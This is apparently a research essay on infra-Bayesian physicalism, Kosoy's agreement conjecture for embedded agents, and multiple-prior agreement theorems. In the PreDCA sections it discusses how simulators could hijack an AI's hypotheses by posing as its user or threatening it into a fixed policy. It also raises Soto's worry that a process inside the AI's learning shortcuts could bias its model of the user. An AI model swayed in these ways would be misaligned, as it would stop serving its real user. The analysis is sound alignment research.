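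Kosoy brought this up on AXRP while discussing a question from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. He had asked what it could mean for an AI to answer honestly if it thinks about truth only from its own point of view. She replied that facts about which programs run and what they return form a domain of truth that different agents share.

Agents can share the domain even if they describe the physical world differently. Suppose Alice's states record only whether a lamp is on, while Bob's also record how warm the bulb is. If the warmth depends only on whether the lamp is on, Kosoy and Appel's results imply that Alice and Bob have the same beliefs about computations. If Bob's states also include a second lamp that displays the output of another program, Bob is sure that this program is running, while Alice has to leave the question open. Bob's belief is more specific than hers but doesn't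 contradict it.

But the robots do need the same list of programs. Suppose a lamp lights exactly when programs P and Q return the same output, and neither robot knows either output. Alice has both programs on her list, so for her the lamp and Q's output together determine P's output. Bob has only P on his list. As far as he can tell, the lamp could be on or off whatever P returns, so his upper probability that P isn't running is 1. A theorem in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* shows that leaving programs off the list never makes beliefs about the others more informative, but it doesn't guarantee that those beliefs stay the same. Since each robot's list has to include its own program, robots with different software would need a shared list that includes both programs.

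### Where an agent's own code comes in

The agent's code matters when it chooses a policy. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, Alice takes the part of her belief in which her program behaves as $\pi$ prescribes, and finds the highest expected loss there:

$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi) = \big(\mathrm{Br}(\zeta \ltimes \Theta) \cap \top_{C_\pi}\big)(L).$$

Here $C_\pi$ is the set of pairs $(y, \alpha)$ consistent with Alice following $\pi$. Intersecting with $\top_{C_\pi}$ keeps only the measures that put all their weight on those pairs. Bob does the same with his program. They start from the same belief but select different parts of it, because Alice wants to know what would happen if her program raised its left hand, and Bob wants to know the same about his.

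The definition of $C_\pi$ has to deal with false memories. If Alice took responsibility for what her program does on every possible input, she would have to include inputs fed to a copy of her along with an invented past. She could then never rely on her memory or learn from it. So Kosoy and Appel count a history only if the universe also runs her program at every earlier point in that history, and only if she would have done what she remembers doing. The computer on which she runs her experiments must also have worked correctly. A general anaesthetic doesn't interrupt a history, because the sequence of observations and actions continues from where it stopped. They called this definition tentative because they had proved little about it.

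The loss function $L$ can also refer to the agent's own code. It must do so if the agent wants to be happy itself, but not if the agent wants Alice to be happy.

If Alice and Bob have identical software, they are one program with two different inputs. A hypothesis on which both cameras work implies that the universe runs the program on both inputs, so the hypothesis doesn't need extra bits to specify which robot is which. The two worlds with the lump of iron take 100 bits each, so both robots give them equal weight.

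The theory also doesn't count how many copies of a program receive the same input. On AXRP, Kosoy argued that there is no good way to count them. Two servers in separate rooms seem to be two copies, but it is less clear whether a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays is one copy or two. She instead treats the universe as either running the program on that input or not, perhaps with some probability.

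So a physicalist agent, unlike a thirder, gives no bonus to theories with more observers. It can ignore hypotheses on which it never exists, because its choice of policy makes no difference there. Hypotheses on which it has every possible experience usually have little influence either, because those experiences all occur whatever it does.

### The same average, different beliefs

Sharing a prior is a stricter requirement here than it was for Aumann. Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and a screen shows one of the same two values. Alice gives a weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the screen shows the program's output, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it shows the opposite. She has no idea what the program returns. On either hypothesis, anyone who knows how the screen works can infer the program's output from it, so Alice is certain that the program is running.

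Bob instead has a single hypothesis, the average of Alice's two. Among other things, it allows the screen to be equally likely to show 0 or 1 whether the program returns 0 or 1. The screen's probabilities are the same in both cases, so Bob's upper probability that the program isn't running is 1.

Alice and Bob have the same overall beliefs about outputs and screens, but Alice is sure that the universe runs the program and Bob is not. This couldn't happen to ordinary Bayesians, whose predictions depend only on the average. Kosoy and Appel say that mixing hypotheses washes information away, but they also prove that no information is lost if the physical state records which hypothesis it belongs to. If Bob's states included the wiring of the screen, he would agree with Alice.

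So Alice and Bob are guaranteed the same beliefs about computations only if they have the same hypotheses and give each one the same prior weight. Copying the prior from one robot to the other ensures this, but robots from different laboratories might divide the same overall belief into hypotheses differently.

It would be enough for their final beliefs on $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ to match, since only those beliefs are used to evaluate policies. Kosoy has considered dropping $\Phi$ and putting a simplicity prior directly on such beliefs, which would make the division irrelevant. She thinks this might be roughly equivalent to the present theory, but she regards finding the right prior as a big open problem and isn't sure that $\Phi$ can be dropped.

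### Whether manifest facts are objective

The effect of mixing adds to Kosoy and Appel's worry that there may be no objective fact about which programs the universe runs. Their own reason was that when a hypothesis implies a fact about computations, the bridge transform counts that fact as manifest in every physical state. Suppose Alice is certain that some eleven-digit number is prime, while Bob has no idea whether it is and thinks that nobody has ever checked. The fact that the number is prime is then manifest for Alice but may well not be for Bob, even if they agree about the position of every atom.

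Kosoy and Appel's partial answer was that once Alice has learned the fact, it is present in the physical universe, and Bob should accept that it is manifest. This seems to work if she learned it by checking. Her memory would be different if the number were not prime, so by Bob's own test the universe has run the computation. But if an engineer wrote the belief into her prior, her memory would be the same whether or not the number was prime. Bob would then have no reason to call the fact manifest, although Alice would still have to under her own hypothesis. So the argument supports agreement about facts that agents have learned, but not about facts they have assumed. Two agents with the same prior would at least make the same assumptions.

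Kosoy and Appel thought the question mattered for AI because a user and an AI with the same loss function may still pursue different things if they disagree about which facts are manifest.

### The monotonicity principle

The 0.5 in the one-program example was only an upper limit. The universe might run the program all the time, because a measure with $\alpha$ = {0} or {1} in every triple also passes the replacement test. More generally, under the 2021 version of the theory, an agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't.

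Kosoy explained on AXRP that any description of the universe might be a coarse version of a finer one, and the finer one might involve more programs. If the agent describes the world with quantum fields, something smaller underneath them could run all sorts of computations. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent's beliefs to become more specific when it moves to a finer description, so the coarse description can't rule any program out.

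This restricts what an agent can effectively want if it judges policies by their worst case. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 5 to a universe that runs a program in which somebody suffers, and a loss of 0 to one that doesn't. The program might be running whatever the agent does, so the worst case is always a loss of 5, and the agent would give up nothing to prevent the suffering. Kosoy and Appel proved that any loss function is equivalent to one that never increases when more facts about computations become manifest and the outputs stay fixed. They called this the *monotonicity principle*.

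In Kosoy's example, an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither experience has to be the worst outcome, having both has to be the best, and having only one falls in between. For any agent that cares only about its own experiences, nothing can be worse than death. More generally, the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and creating an extra, disconnected world can never make things worse overall.

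On AXRP, Kosoy called the principle "the weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, and it seems coherent to prefer that such worlds not exist. She and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that people aren't perfect physicalists, since it took us centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that one should accept its odd consequences.

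### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, posted in April 2025, removes the principle. Ogren, who credits Kosoy with all the mathematics, renames the original operation the *liberal* bridge transform and defines a *conservative* one. The conservative transform takes the liberal one and keeps only the measures that can't be changed to make fewer facts manifest. It then adds whatever the replacement test requires, along with the mixtures, so that the result is a legitimate belief.

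In the one-program example, the liberal transform allows probability distributions that give the program anywhere from a 0 to 0.5 probability of not running, while the conservative transform allows only those that give exactly 0.5. Under the conservative transform, if the program has no effect on the world, the agent can be certain that it isn't running. An agent can therefore prefer that a program not run and act on that preference.

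Kosoy and Appel considered a similar solution in 2021, but were reluctant to adopt it because it conflicted with their results about refinement. The conservative transform has the same drawback. Making a hypothesis more specific always makes the resulting beliefs about computations more specific under the liberal transform, but not always under the conservative one. Ogren gives a small counterexample with one possible physical state and a computation that has two possible results. An agent that knows nothing about the result is certain that the universe doesn't run the computation, while an agent that is certain of the result but otherwise has the same beliefs is certain that the universe does run it.

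In the disagreement about the prime number, Bob's hypothesis under the 2021 theory left open whether the universe had run the computation, so Alice's view was one of the possibilities he allowed. In a case like Ogren's, the 2025 theory would make Bob certain that Alice was wrong, even though their hypotheses differ only in that hers includes the answer.

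## The agreement conjecture, condition by condition

Two physicalist robots with the same prior have the same beliefs about computations before they observe anything. Kosoy's agreement conjecture is about what they believe later, once each has seen the universe from its own place in it. In the fullest version she has given, she calls the agents Alice and Bobcat and lists five conditions:

- (i) They live in the same physical universe.
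- (ii) The causal link between them is tight enough for each to see what the other sees.
- (iii) Neither has a privileged location in the universe.
- (iv) Their priors are similar or compatible.
- (v) Their utility functions are similar. Kosoy marked this one "maybe needed?".

Kosoy thinks it's plausible that such agents converge to similar or compatible beliefs, no matter how complicated it is to translate between their points of view. For example, Alice might be a person who sees and hears, and Bobcat a machine that senses radio waves. Kosoy didn't define "tight", "compatible" or "converge", so the claim is still informal.

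### What each condition excludes

Suppose simulators in another universe run Bobcat's program and feed it a faked version of Alice's office, while the real Alice is in our universe and has never heard of them. Bobcat would be right to think it was in a simulation, and Alice would be right to think she wasn't. Condition (i) excludes this case, in which we shouldn't want them to agree.

The condition is harder to state for physicalists than it looks. If our universe and the simulators' universe both ran Bobcat's program on the same inputs, Kosoy and Appel's theory would not determine which one Bobcat was in. So the condition presumably has to require that a single universe runs both agents' programs on their actual histories. Bobcat can't check this from the inside, but an engineer who builds Bobcat in her own office can be fairly confident of it, because if she is in a simulation, so is Bobcat.

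Ann and Ben, who had different sensors for the same die, fail condition (ii). So does an Alice who keeps a diary that Bobcat can't read. The condition requires Alice and Bobcat to share their evidence, which is much stronger than anything Aumann needed. His agents know each other's posteriors but can keep their evidence private. Two ordinary Bayesians with the same prior and the same evidence automatically have the same posteriors, so the conjecture would be trivial for them if we read the condition literally. For such agents, the interesting question is how much of each other's evidence they can miss and still agree.

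Kosoy described a way to measure this in a proposal for how an AI could identify its user. One agent acts at random, and the measure is how many bits the other agent's observations reveal about the action. If Alice presses one of eight keys at random and Bobcat's camera always shows which one, the measure is 3 bits. If the camera fails half the time, it is 1.5 bits. Kosoy noted that a user can see every symbol an AI displays, but thought it less clear whether the AI's sensors could pick up every nerve signal in the user's brain. The user may therefore observe the AI's actions much more completely than the AI observes the user's.

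Condition (iii) excludes Cartesian agents, such as the two robots that each gave odds of 16 to 1 that the lump of iron was under its own feet. It may also exclude people, since Kosoy doubts that humans are physicalists. If Alice is a Cartesian human and Bobcat is a physicalist, Alice will give odds of 16 to 1 that the iron is under her feet, while Bobcat will give even odds.

Kosoy's remedy for this is an agent she calls *transcartesian*, which treats its own position as ordinary but its user's as privileged. Each of its hypotheses must include a rule for finding the user's observations and actions in the physical world, and the prior gives less weight to hypotheses with longer rules. A transcartesian Bobcat working for Alice would therefore adopt her odds of 16 to 1. It might also come to believe in a simulation that a physicalist would find unlikely. Kosoy didn't consider this a problem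 for alignment, because Alice would find the same simulation convincing. But this design makes Bobcat agree with Alice by giving it her bias, which doesn't ensure that they are right about the iron.

The remaining conditions exclude agents whose simplicity priors use very different programming languages. They may also exclude agents who want different things, but Kosoy qualifies that condition with "maybe".

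### Bridge rules no longer matter

One of Kosoy's two reasons for expecting agreement is that different bridge rules no longer lead to different probabilities. As in the iron example, two physicalists who use the same language give each universe the same weight, wherever they are in it.

A hypothesis can still single out an agent, but every agent penalizes it by the same amount. According to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a law of physics that changed when one agent's camera went black would take roughly as many extra bits to describe as that agent's source code contains. If Bobcat's code is a million bits long, both Alice and Bobcat apply a penalty of about a million bits to a law that singles out Bobcat. Simulators also lose the advantage that short bridge rules gave them. Kosoy and Appel expected hostile simulation hypotheses to remain possible but no longer be overwhelmingly more likely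 than the truth, which should make it easier to defend against them with algorithms that look for consensus.

This argument covers the hypotheses' starting weights, but not how the agents update on evidence. Each agent tests a universe by checking whether it runs that agent's own program on the history the agent remembers, and a universe can pass Bobcat's test while failing Alice's.

Suppose Alice and Bobcat wake up together in a red room, which is the first thing either of them has seen. Under one hypothesis, the room exists and both of them are in it. Under the other, there is no red room, but somebody is trying to predict Bobcat's behaviour by running its program on a picture of Alice in a red room. Bobcat's program receives that input under both hypotheses, so Bobcat has to take both into account. Alice's program runs only under the first, so she can ignore the second. They started with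 the same priors and are in the same room, but they now have different beliefs.

If the prediction ends there, the difference disappears as soon as Bobcat sees something else. But if the predictor goes on to supply Bobcat with a whole life, this becomes a simulation hypothesis, and removing bridge rules doesn't settle the disagreement.

### A simulation has to include Alice

Kosoy's other argument addresses this case. Suppose Bobcat finds it plausible that it is in a simulation. To fool Bobcat forever, the simulators have to show it everything it would see in an ordinary world. Bobcat sees what Alice sees and how she reacts, so the simulators have to work out how she would react. Kosoy infers that they need a detailed simulation of Alice. Under the theory, a universe that runs Alice's program on her inputs contains Alice. The simulation hypothesis therefore accounts for Alice's experiences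 as well as Bobcat's, and she has to consider it plausible too.

The argument changes what we should expect of the Holy One and the milkmaid. The simulators have no interest in the milkmaid, but if she talks to the Holy One every morning, they have to simulate her anyway. She then has a reason to wonder whether she is in their simulation.

Someone suggested to Kosoy that simulators could make small changes to physics to form a closer link with an AI than its user has. She defended the central step by replying that the AI would reject a simulation that failed to imitate ordinary reality. The simulators therefore have to compute the AI and the user responding to each other.

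Fooling Bobcat forever may be easier than it sounds. On AXRP, Filan and Kosoy discussed simulators who convince an AI that something terrible will happen if it ever departs from a certain policy. The AI never departs from it, so it never sees the prediction fail. If Kosoy's argument works, Alice has to take this threat seriously too, so she and Bobcat would agree, though not in a reassuring way.

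### A crude Alice

The weakest step seems to be the inference that the simulators need a detailed Alice because they have to work out how she would react. They need only enough of her to produce what Bobcat can see. Kosoy granted that in practice there may be room for simulations with a coarse-grained user, and she was more concerned about a simulated user so crude that it doesn't register as an agent at all. She suggested that the definition of a user might have to include coarsely simulated agents. Alternatively, it might turn out that any coarse-grained agent has to be a real agent with a similar loss function, which would remove the problem. She thought settling this would probably take more mathematics.

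It's unclear how crude the simulation could be. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a long thread of her research notes, Kosoy suggested that imitating people may be qualitatively easier than acting intelligently in the world at large. Emulating a whole brain would take a lot of computing power, but she thought there might be a middle ground where a learning algorithm imitates a person well enough in practice. Simulators could presumably use such an algorithm too, although it might still make a mistake eventually.

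The theory itself distinguishes a crude Alice from a real one. Someone once asked Kosoy to compare two programs. One settles whether a mathematical theory is consistent. The other simulates a person who gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction in that theory, and it reports whether the person screamed. You can infer either program's answer from the other's. Kosoy replied that they still differ, because simulating the person also involves computing everything the person outputs along the way. By the same reasoning, a universe that computes only Alice's visible behaviour doesn't necessarily run Alice.

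The real Alice can then have evidence that the crude one lacks. Suppose she tosses a coin twenty times in private and remembers the results. Simulators who care only about what Bobcat sees don't need to decide how the coin landed. Under this simulation hypothesis, nothing runs Alice's program with her actual history, so she can ignore the hypothesis, but Bobcat can't.

Asking Alice for the twenty results doesn't help Bobcat, because the simulators can make some up, and the crude Alice will report them as confidently as the real one would. Her report is equally likely on both hypotheses, so Bobcat's odds don't change. The two agents can tell each other their opinions as often as they like and still disagree. Aumann's proof doesn't rule this out, because it requires Alice's cells to cover every state in the meet cell $M$. Here $M$ includes a state in which Alice doesn't exist, and none of her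 cells contains it.

Two agents can also give different weights to a hypothesis that both have to consider. Suppose the simulation hypothesis and the ordinary one have equal prior weights, and the simulators use a detailed Alice with probability 1/100 and a crude one otherwise. In ordinary Bayesian terms, Bobcat's experiences are equally likely on either hypothesis, so it gives the simulation a probability of 1/2. Alice's experiences are a hundred times less likely in the simulation, so she gives it 1/101. Both take the simulation seriously in some sense, but they would probably act very differently.

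### How much a tighter link would help

A stronger version of condition (ii) would answer several of these objections. If Bobcat could see every nerve signal in Alice's brain, it would notice a crude imitation, so the simulators would have to use a detailed Alice every time. Alice could no longer hide her coin tosses from Bobcat. Her experiences and Bobcat's would be equally likely in the simulation, and if they had identical priors, both would give the simulation a probability of 1/2.

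But a tighter link doesn't make up for different priors, because shared evidence can't change anyone's odds between an ordinary world and a perfect simulation of it.

Full agreement also requires the converse, that any simulation Alice finds plausible is plausible to Bobcat too, so a simulation that fools Alice must contain a detailed Bobcat. If all she sees of Bobcat is a screen, the simulators need only produce the right symbols on it. That might require running Bobcat's program if there is no shorter way to get the symbols, but it might not. To rule out a simulation without a detailed Bobcat, Alice would have to take in everything that Bobcat's sensors and memory contain, which would be very hard for a human.

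Strengthening the condition makes the conjecture easier to believe but less useful, because fewer pairs of agents meet the condition. A theorem that applied to real users would probably have to set a quantitative limit on disagreement, depending on how much of each agent the other failed to see.

### What would count as a posterior

Someone has to define Alice's and Bobcat's posteriors before anyone can prove that they converge. Kosoy and Appel's formula for the loss of a policy has no step where the agent conditions on what it has seen. Kosoy told Filan that the agent decides on a policy in advance. In practice, it then behaves after each observation as if certain hypotheses had become more likely.

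One could try to define a posterior from this behaviour. Suppose Bobcat gives equal weight to two hypotheses, only one of which involves a red room. Its policy for red rooms does not affect its loss under the other hypothesis, so when Bobcat finds itself in a red room, it acts as if it were certain of the hypothesis that involves one.

A hypothesis can influence a choice either because it is likely or because a lot is at stake if it's true. If Bobcat's action changes the loss by 1 on one hypothesis and by 100 on another, the second will dominate the choice even if both have the same weight. If we inferred Bobcat's posterior from its behaviour, we would then mix up what it believes with what it wants. This is one way the doubtful condition about utilities could matter.

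Infra-Bayesianism has an update rule. On AXRP, Kosoy said that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in terms of partial orders over policies. But it isn't clear how to compare an ordering of Alice's policies with an ordering of Bobcat's, because the two agents have different actions available.

Mutual prediction creates another difficulty. Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem applies only if each agent's prior gives some weight to whatever the other thinks possible. Kosoy pointed out that when several agents try to predict one another, they can't all have hypotheses that describe the others exactly, because that leads to a kind of paradox. A Bayesian with no correct hypothesis can go wrong even about things it should be able to learn. In an example she discussed with Filan, an agent watches a string of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the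 odd-numbered bits behave in a way its prior doesn't allow for. The agent may then fail to learn even the pattern in the even-numbered bits. If Alice's behaviour is like the odd-numbered bits, Bobcat's failure to model her could distort its beliefs about the rest of the world.

Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by using sets of distributions, because the true environment only has to lie somewhere in the set. But the guarantee Kosoy described is about how much expected utility the agent will get, so Alice and Bobcat could both get the guaranteed utility without having the same beliefs.

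### What is left to converge

In a later note on learning, Kosoy wrote that agents can't in general learn hypotheses about the physical universe because of *traps*, actions with irreversible consequences. Suppose a door locks behind anyone who goes through it, and the other side holds either a garden or a pit. An agent that thinks the pit is likely enough will never go through, so it will never find out which is there. If Alice thinks the pit is 30% likely, Bobcat thinks it is 60% likely, and both stay outside, they can keep disagreeing forever. The simulators' threat of something terrible is also a trap of this kind.

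Kosoy thinks that agents can learn about mathematics, meaning the outputs of programs, if they have ample computing resources and we ignore any side effects of running the programs. In her definition, the agent first experiments with programs on a computer while cut off from outside observations. It then uses the results to write the program that will deal with the world. The agent has a class of hypotheses about mathematics to choose from, but only one prior about physics.

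An agent that learns in this way plans almost as an ideal Bayesian with that prior would. It still uses its observations when it acts, but it isn't guaranteed to learn the truth about physics. So Alice and Bobcat could converge on what programs return, as two competent mathematicians would, but their agreement about the universe would have to come from having the same prior and seeing the same things. Condition (iv) therefore matters much more than its place near the end of the list suggests.

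Agents can sometimes learn about physics despite traps. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel suggested that if an experiment would reveal the true hypothesis at little loss to the agent, it should be possible to prove that the agent will do nearly as well as if it had known the truth from the start. A convergence theorem could assume that such an experiment exists. That theorem would help Alice and Bobcat with the door if one of them could drop a stone through the keyhole and listen, but it wouldn't help with a perfect simulation, which no experiment can reveal.

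Kosoy proposed removing the monotonicity principle, but even in the revised theory, she thinks an agent can learn that a program is running and can't confidently learn that one isn't. Alice and Bobcat might therefore both learn that the universe runs Alice's program. To reject the simulation together, they would also need to know that no simulator's program is running, which they couldn't confidently learn.

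### Related theorems

Several recent theorems come close to parts of the conjecture. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) proves an agreement theorem that doesn't assume an underlying set of states of the world. The theorem requires a shared prior, common knowledge of the posteriors, and a physical theory that gives a joint probability distribution for three measurement outcomes: Alice's, Bob's, and the one that decides whether the event occurred. This looks promising for physicalists, since each of their hypotheses has its own set of physical states.

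But they may not have the joint distribution. On AXRP, Kosoy sketched a physicalist hypothesis for quantum mechanics in which the universe measures every observable. The hypothesis gives each observable its usual probabilities but doesn't constrain the correlations between observables. She believed the bridge transform would recover all the normal predictions, which might be enough for the theorem, but she described this work as very preliminary.

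*The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa, 2025) treats the two agents as separate laboratories that estimate the probability of the same quantum property. It replaces common knowledge with a hierarchy of certainty, and proves that the estimates are equal if all the measurements and events commute, which roughly means that the order of the measurements doesn't matter. These agents are also in the physical world, but they don't have to work out whether they exist.

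*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a convergence theorem for Bayesian agents that are part of the universe they predict. Under its assumptions, an agent's predictions become indistinguishable from the true probabilities. Since the universe contains the agent and perhaps others like it, the agent also comes to predict itself and them consistently. This may be the closest proved result to what Kosoy wants. However, the theorem concerns only predictions, so two such agents could still disagree about whether they were in a simulation that exactly matched the ordinary world.

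### An AI and its user

Kosoy proposed the conjecture while working on PreDCA, a protocol for aligning an AI with its user. In a comment under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, she called the protocol the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. The AI searches its hypotheses for the agent that is its user, infers what that agent wants, and acts accordingly. A simulator could try to exploit this with a hypothesis in which the simulator is the AI's user.

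If the conjecture is true, the AI will converge to hypotheses that all contain the real user, causally linked to the AI in the way that identifies her as the user. Any difference between its beliefs and hers will be due to its better reasoning. A simulator could then influence the AI only through a hypothesis that the user should also believe, and in which the AI would still be working for her. Kosoy hoped this would mean the protocol needed no separate filter for hostile hypotheses. She later said that some filtering would still be needed, because the AI should discard any hypothesis with no user or more than one.

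Kosoy has proposed an alternative, a field called *metacosmology* that would study what kinds of universes contain intelligent life and what the minds in them want. Its results might in principle let engineers give an AI an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but she thought this could be very difficult in practice.

Martín Soto, who has written about PreDCA, objected that the danger might come from how the AI updates its beliefs rather than from the hypotheses themselves. If an AI simply checked every hypothesis by brute force, nothing else could interfere. But a realistic AI would use complicated shortcuts, and a process with its own aims could arise within them. That process could then favour hypotheses that were slightly wrong about the user in ways that changed the AI's actions. Soto thought an agreement theorem would make such errors harder to exploit but would not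 rule them out.

Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm proven, or at least conjectured on good grounds, to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability, instead of relying on shortcuts of this kind. She compared this to existing proofs about simpler learning algorithms, some of which assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. She treated the risk that a computation might hack the computer it runs on as a separate problem, which she proposed to handle by hardening the system and choosing the prior carefully. She hoped for a theorem that would rule out undesirable hypotheses completely, but left its exact assumptions for future work.

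Soto accepted this and said he had misunderstood the role of mathematical guarantees in the protocol. The reply answers his objection if such an algorithm exists. But the protocol now needs two unproved results instead of one: an agreement theorem for ideal agents, and a proof that the AI's algorithm is close enough to an ideal agent. Kosoy's note on traps also suggests that an algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge to the correct hypothesis about physics without further assumptions.

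### Where the conjecture stands

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof of the conjecture or a counterexample to it, and Kosoy doesn't appear to have withdrawn it. About a year after the original article, she commented under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that she had made little progress on the theory's open problems and had found no new problems with it. She has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, so any later work may use that name.

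The conjecture is hard to refute as well as to prove because it hasn't been stated formally. Alice's private coin tosses look like a counterexample, but Kosoy could reply that if Bobcat can't see what Alice remembers, the causal link between them isn't tight enough for the conjecture to apply.

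## Agreement when beliefs are not single probability distributions

Aumann's proof adds up the probabilities that a single prior gives to the cells of an agent's information partition. Kosoy and Appel's agents hold a set of distributions for each hypothesis, so there is no single sum to compute. A two-coin example shows that the theorem fails under the simplest extension, in which two agents start with the same set and condition every distribution in it on what they learn.

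### Do the coins match?

Coin X is fair. Coin Y lands heads with an unknown probability *p*. The tosses are independent. Ann and Ben share a set of priors that contains one prior for every *p* from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both coins out of sight and tells Ben whether they match, while Ann learns nothing.

Every prior in the set gives heads on X a probability of 1/2, so Ann's posterior is exactly 1/2. The chance of a match is also 1/2 for every *p*, so Ben's calculation is short:

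$$P_p(X \text{ heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\frac12\, p}{\frac12} = p, \qquad P_p(X \text{ heads} \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{\frac12 (1-p)}{\frac12} = 1-p.$$

Since *p* can be anything, Ben's posteriors for heads fill the whole interval from 0 to 1, whichever answer he gets. Ann can work this out without hearing the answer, Ben knows that she can, and so on. It is therefore common knowledge that her probability for heads is 1/2 and his range from 0 to 1, although they started with the same set of priors and follow the same rule.

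Ben and Ann would still disagree if he announced his posteriors, because he would announce the same interval in either case. If he told her the answer itself, they would agree, but only because she would give up her probability of 1/2 and become as uncertain as he is.

*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigated when this effect occurs. *Dilation* means that an agent's range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the agent learns. This is less mysterious than it looks, because the answer is evidence about X for every *p* except 1/2. A match suggests that X landed heads if Y nearly always lands heads, and tails if Y nearly always lands tails. Ben doesn't know which way Y is biased, so he can't tell which result for X the answer supports.

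The result is still awkward because, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian principle that free information is worth having before a final decision. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if X landed heads, and both people judge a purchase by its worst case. Ann buys one, since every prior gives her an expected gain of 10 cents. Ben would have done the same before hearing the answer, but now he has to allow for a probability of 0 and an expected loss of 40 cents, so he refuses and gives up that expected gain.

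### The step that fails

For any one value of *p*, Aumann's sum works as usual. Ben's two posteriors average to

$$\tfrac12\, p + \tfrac12 (1-p) = \tfrac12,$$

which is Ann's figure. But the proof also needs the posterior to be the same number in every cell. Ben's set is the same in both cells, while the posterior from any particular prior changes from *p* to 1 − *p*. Knowing the set tells us only that the average lies somewhere between its ends.

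Zhang and colleagues proved that if two agents share a set of priors and condition every member, they can't agree to disagree about the lowest or highest probability of an event unless a certain dilation occurs. To see why for the lowest probability, let *a* be Ann's lowest posterior and *b* be Ben's, and suppose both are common knowledge. For each prior, the probability of the event given the meet cell *M* is an average of that prior's posteriors in Ann's cells, which are all at least *a*. So the lowest probability given *M* is at least *a*, and by the same reasoning at least *b*. If *a* and *b* differ, the smaller one is strictly below the lowest probability given *M*, so that agent's lower limit has dropped and would have dropped whatever the agent had learned.

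More data won't necessarily help. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* quotes several researchers who contrast dilation with Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, and conditioning every member of a set can also prevent merging. Suppose Ann's set contains biases for coin Y from 0 to 0.6, Ben's contains biases from 0.4 to 1, and they watch a million tosses. A prior that gives probability 1 to a bias of 0.1 still does so afterwards, so both ranges barely change. Kosoy and Appel's agents can avoid this by treating the biases as separate hypotheses, each with its own prior weight.

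### Overlap instead of equality

*Agreeing to Disagree with Multiple Priors* (Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva, 2010) proves a weaker theorem for two agents who each have a set of priors. If their sets of posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those sets overlap. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agents condition every prior in their sets. The two sets of priors can differ, but they must have at least one prior in common. Each set must also be closed and *connected* (roughly, all in one piece), and every prior must give positive probability to every combination of the agents' cells that can occur.

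The proof uses the average again. If both agents have a certain prior, its probability for the event given *M* lies between the ends of both Ann's and Ben's posterior sets. Because each agent's set of priors is connected, the posterior sets have no gaps, so both contain this probability. In the coin example, it is 1/2.

The condition about gaps is necessary. Suppose Ann and Ben share a set of just two priors, one split evenly between states 1 and 3 and the other split evenly between states 2 and 4. Ann learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, Ben learns nothing, and both assess the probability of the event {2, 3}. Whichever Ann learns, one prior gives her a posterior of 0 and the other gives her 1, so her set of posteriors is {0, 1}. Both priors give Ben 1/2, so his set is {1/2}. The two sets have no number in common.

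Whether people's beliefs overlap affects whether they will bet with each other. Ben's interval from 0 to 1 overlaps with Ann's 1/2, and if he judges bets by their worst case, there is no price at which he would buy a ticket from her or sell her one. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva report that Billot and colleagues in 2000, and Kajii and Ui in 2006, showed that, with some qualifications, when agents who judge by the worst case have beliefs that don't overlap, there is a bet that all of them want to make.

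Even overlap depends on the updating rule. Some statisticians use *maximum likelihood updating*, in which an agent keeps only the priors that made its evidence most probable and conditions those on the evidence. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva built a nine-state example in which overlap fails under this rule. The shared set of priors consists of the uniform distributions on {1, 2, 3}, {4, 6, 8} and {5, 7, 9}, and all their mixtures. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9}. Ben's are {1, 6, 8}, {2, 3, 5} and {4, 7, 9}. The event is {2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9}.

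If the state is 2, both agents keep only the distribution over 1, 2 and 3. The event contains two of the three states in Ann's cell, so she says 2/3. Under that distribution only 2 and 3 are possible in Ben's cell, and both are in the event, so he says 1. In their other cells they keep different priors, but Ann still says 2/3 and Ben still says 1, so the disagreement is common knowledge. If a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs is priced at 80 cents, Ann would sell it and Ben would buy it. Ben's numbers come from different priors in different cells, much like those of Lederman's Odds. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva show that this rule guarantees overlap if the sets of priors are convex, the priors each agent has kept are common knowledge, and both agents have kept at least one of the same priors.

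Kajii and Ui had proved related theorems in 2005 and 2009. According to Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva, the 2005 theorem requires the agents to share a set of priors and their posteriors to form closed intervals. The 2009 theorem allows any updating rule, as long as the agents' sets of priors overlap and their sets of posteriors are closed and convex. The nine-state example seems to meet those conditions, yet its sets of posteriors don't overlap, so the 2009 theorem presumably also requires the posteriors to fit the priors in some way.

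### Could infra-Bayesian beliefs qualify?

Infra-Bayesian beliefs have no gaps, because they are convex. The theorem's other conditions need more care, because Kosoy and Appel's sets also contain measures that add up to less than one. For example, the belief that a coin is fair includes a measure with 1/2 on heads and 0 on tails. If an agent conditioned this measure and rescaled it to add up to one, the result would assign probability 1 to heads. The theorem therefore makes sense only for the measures that already add up to one.

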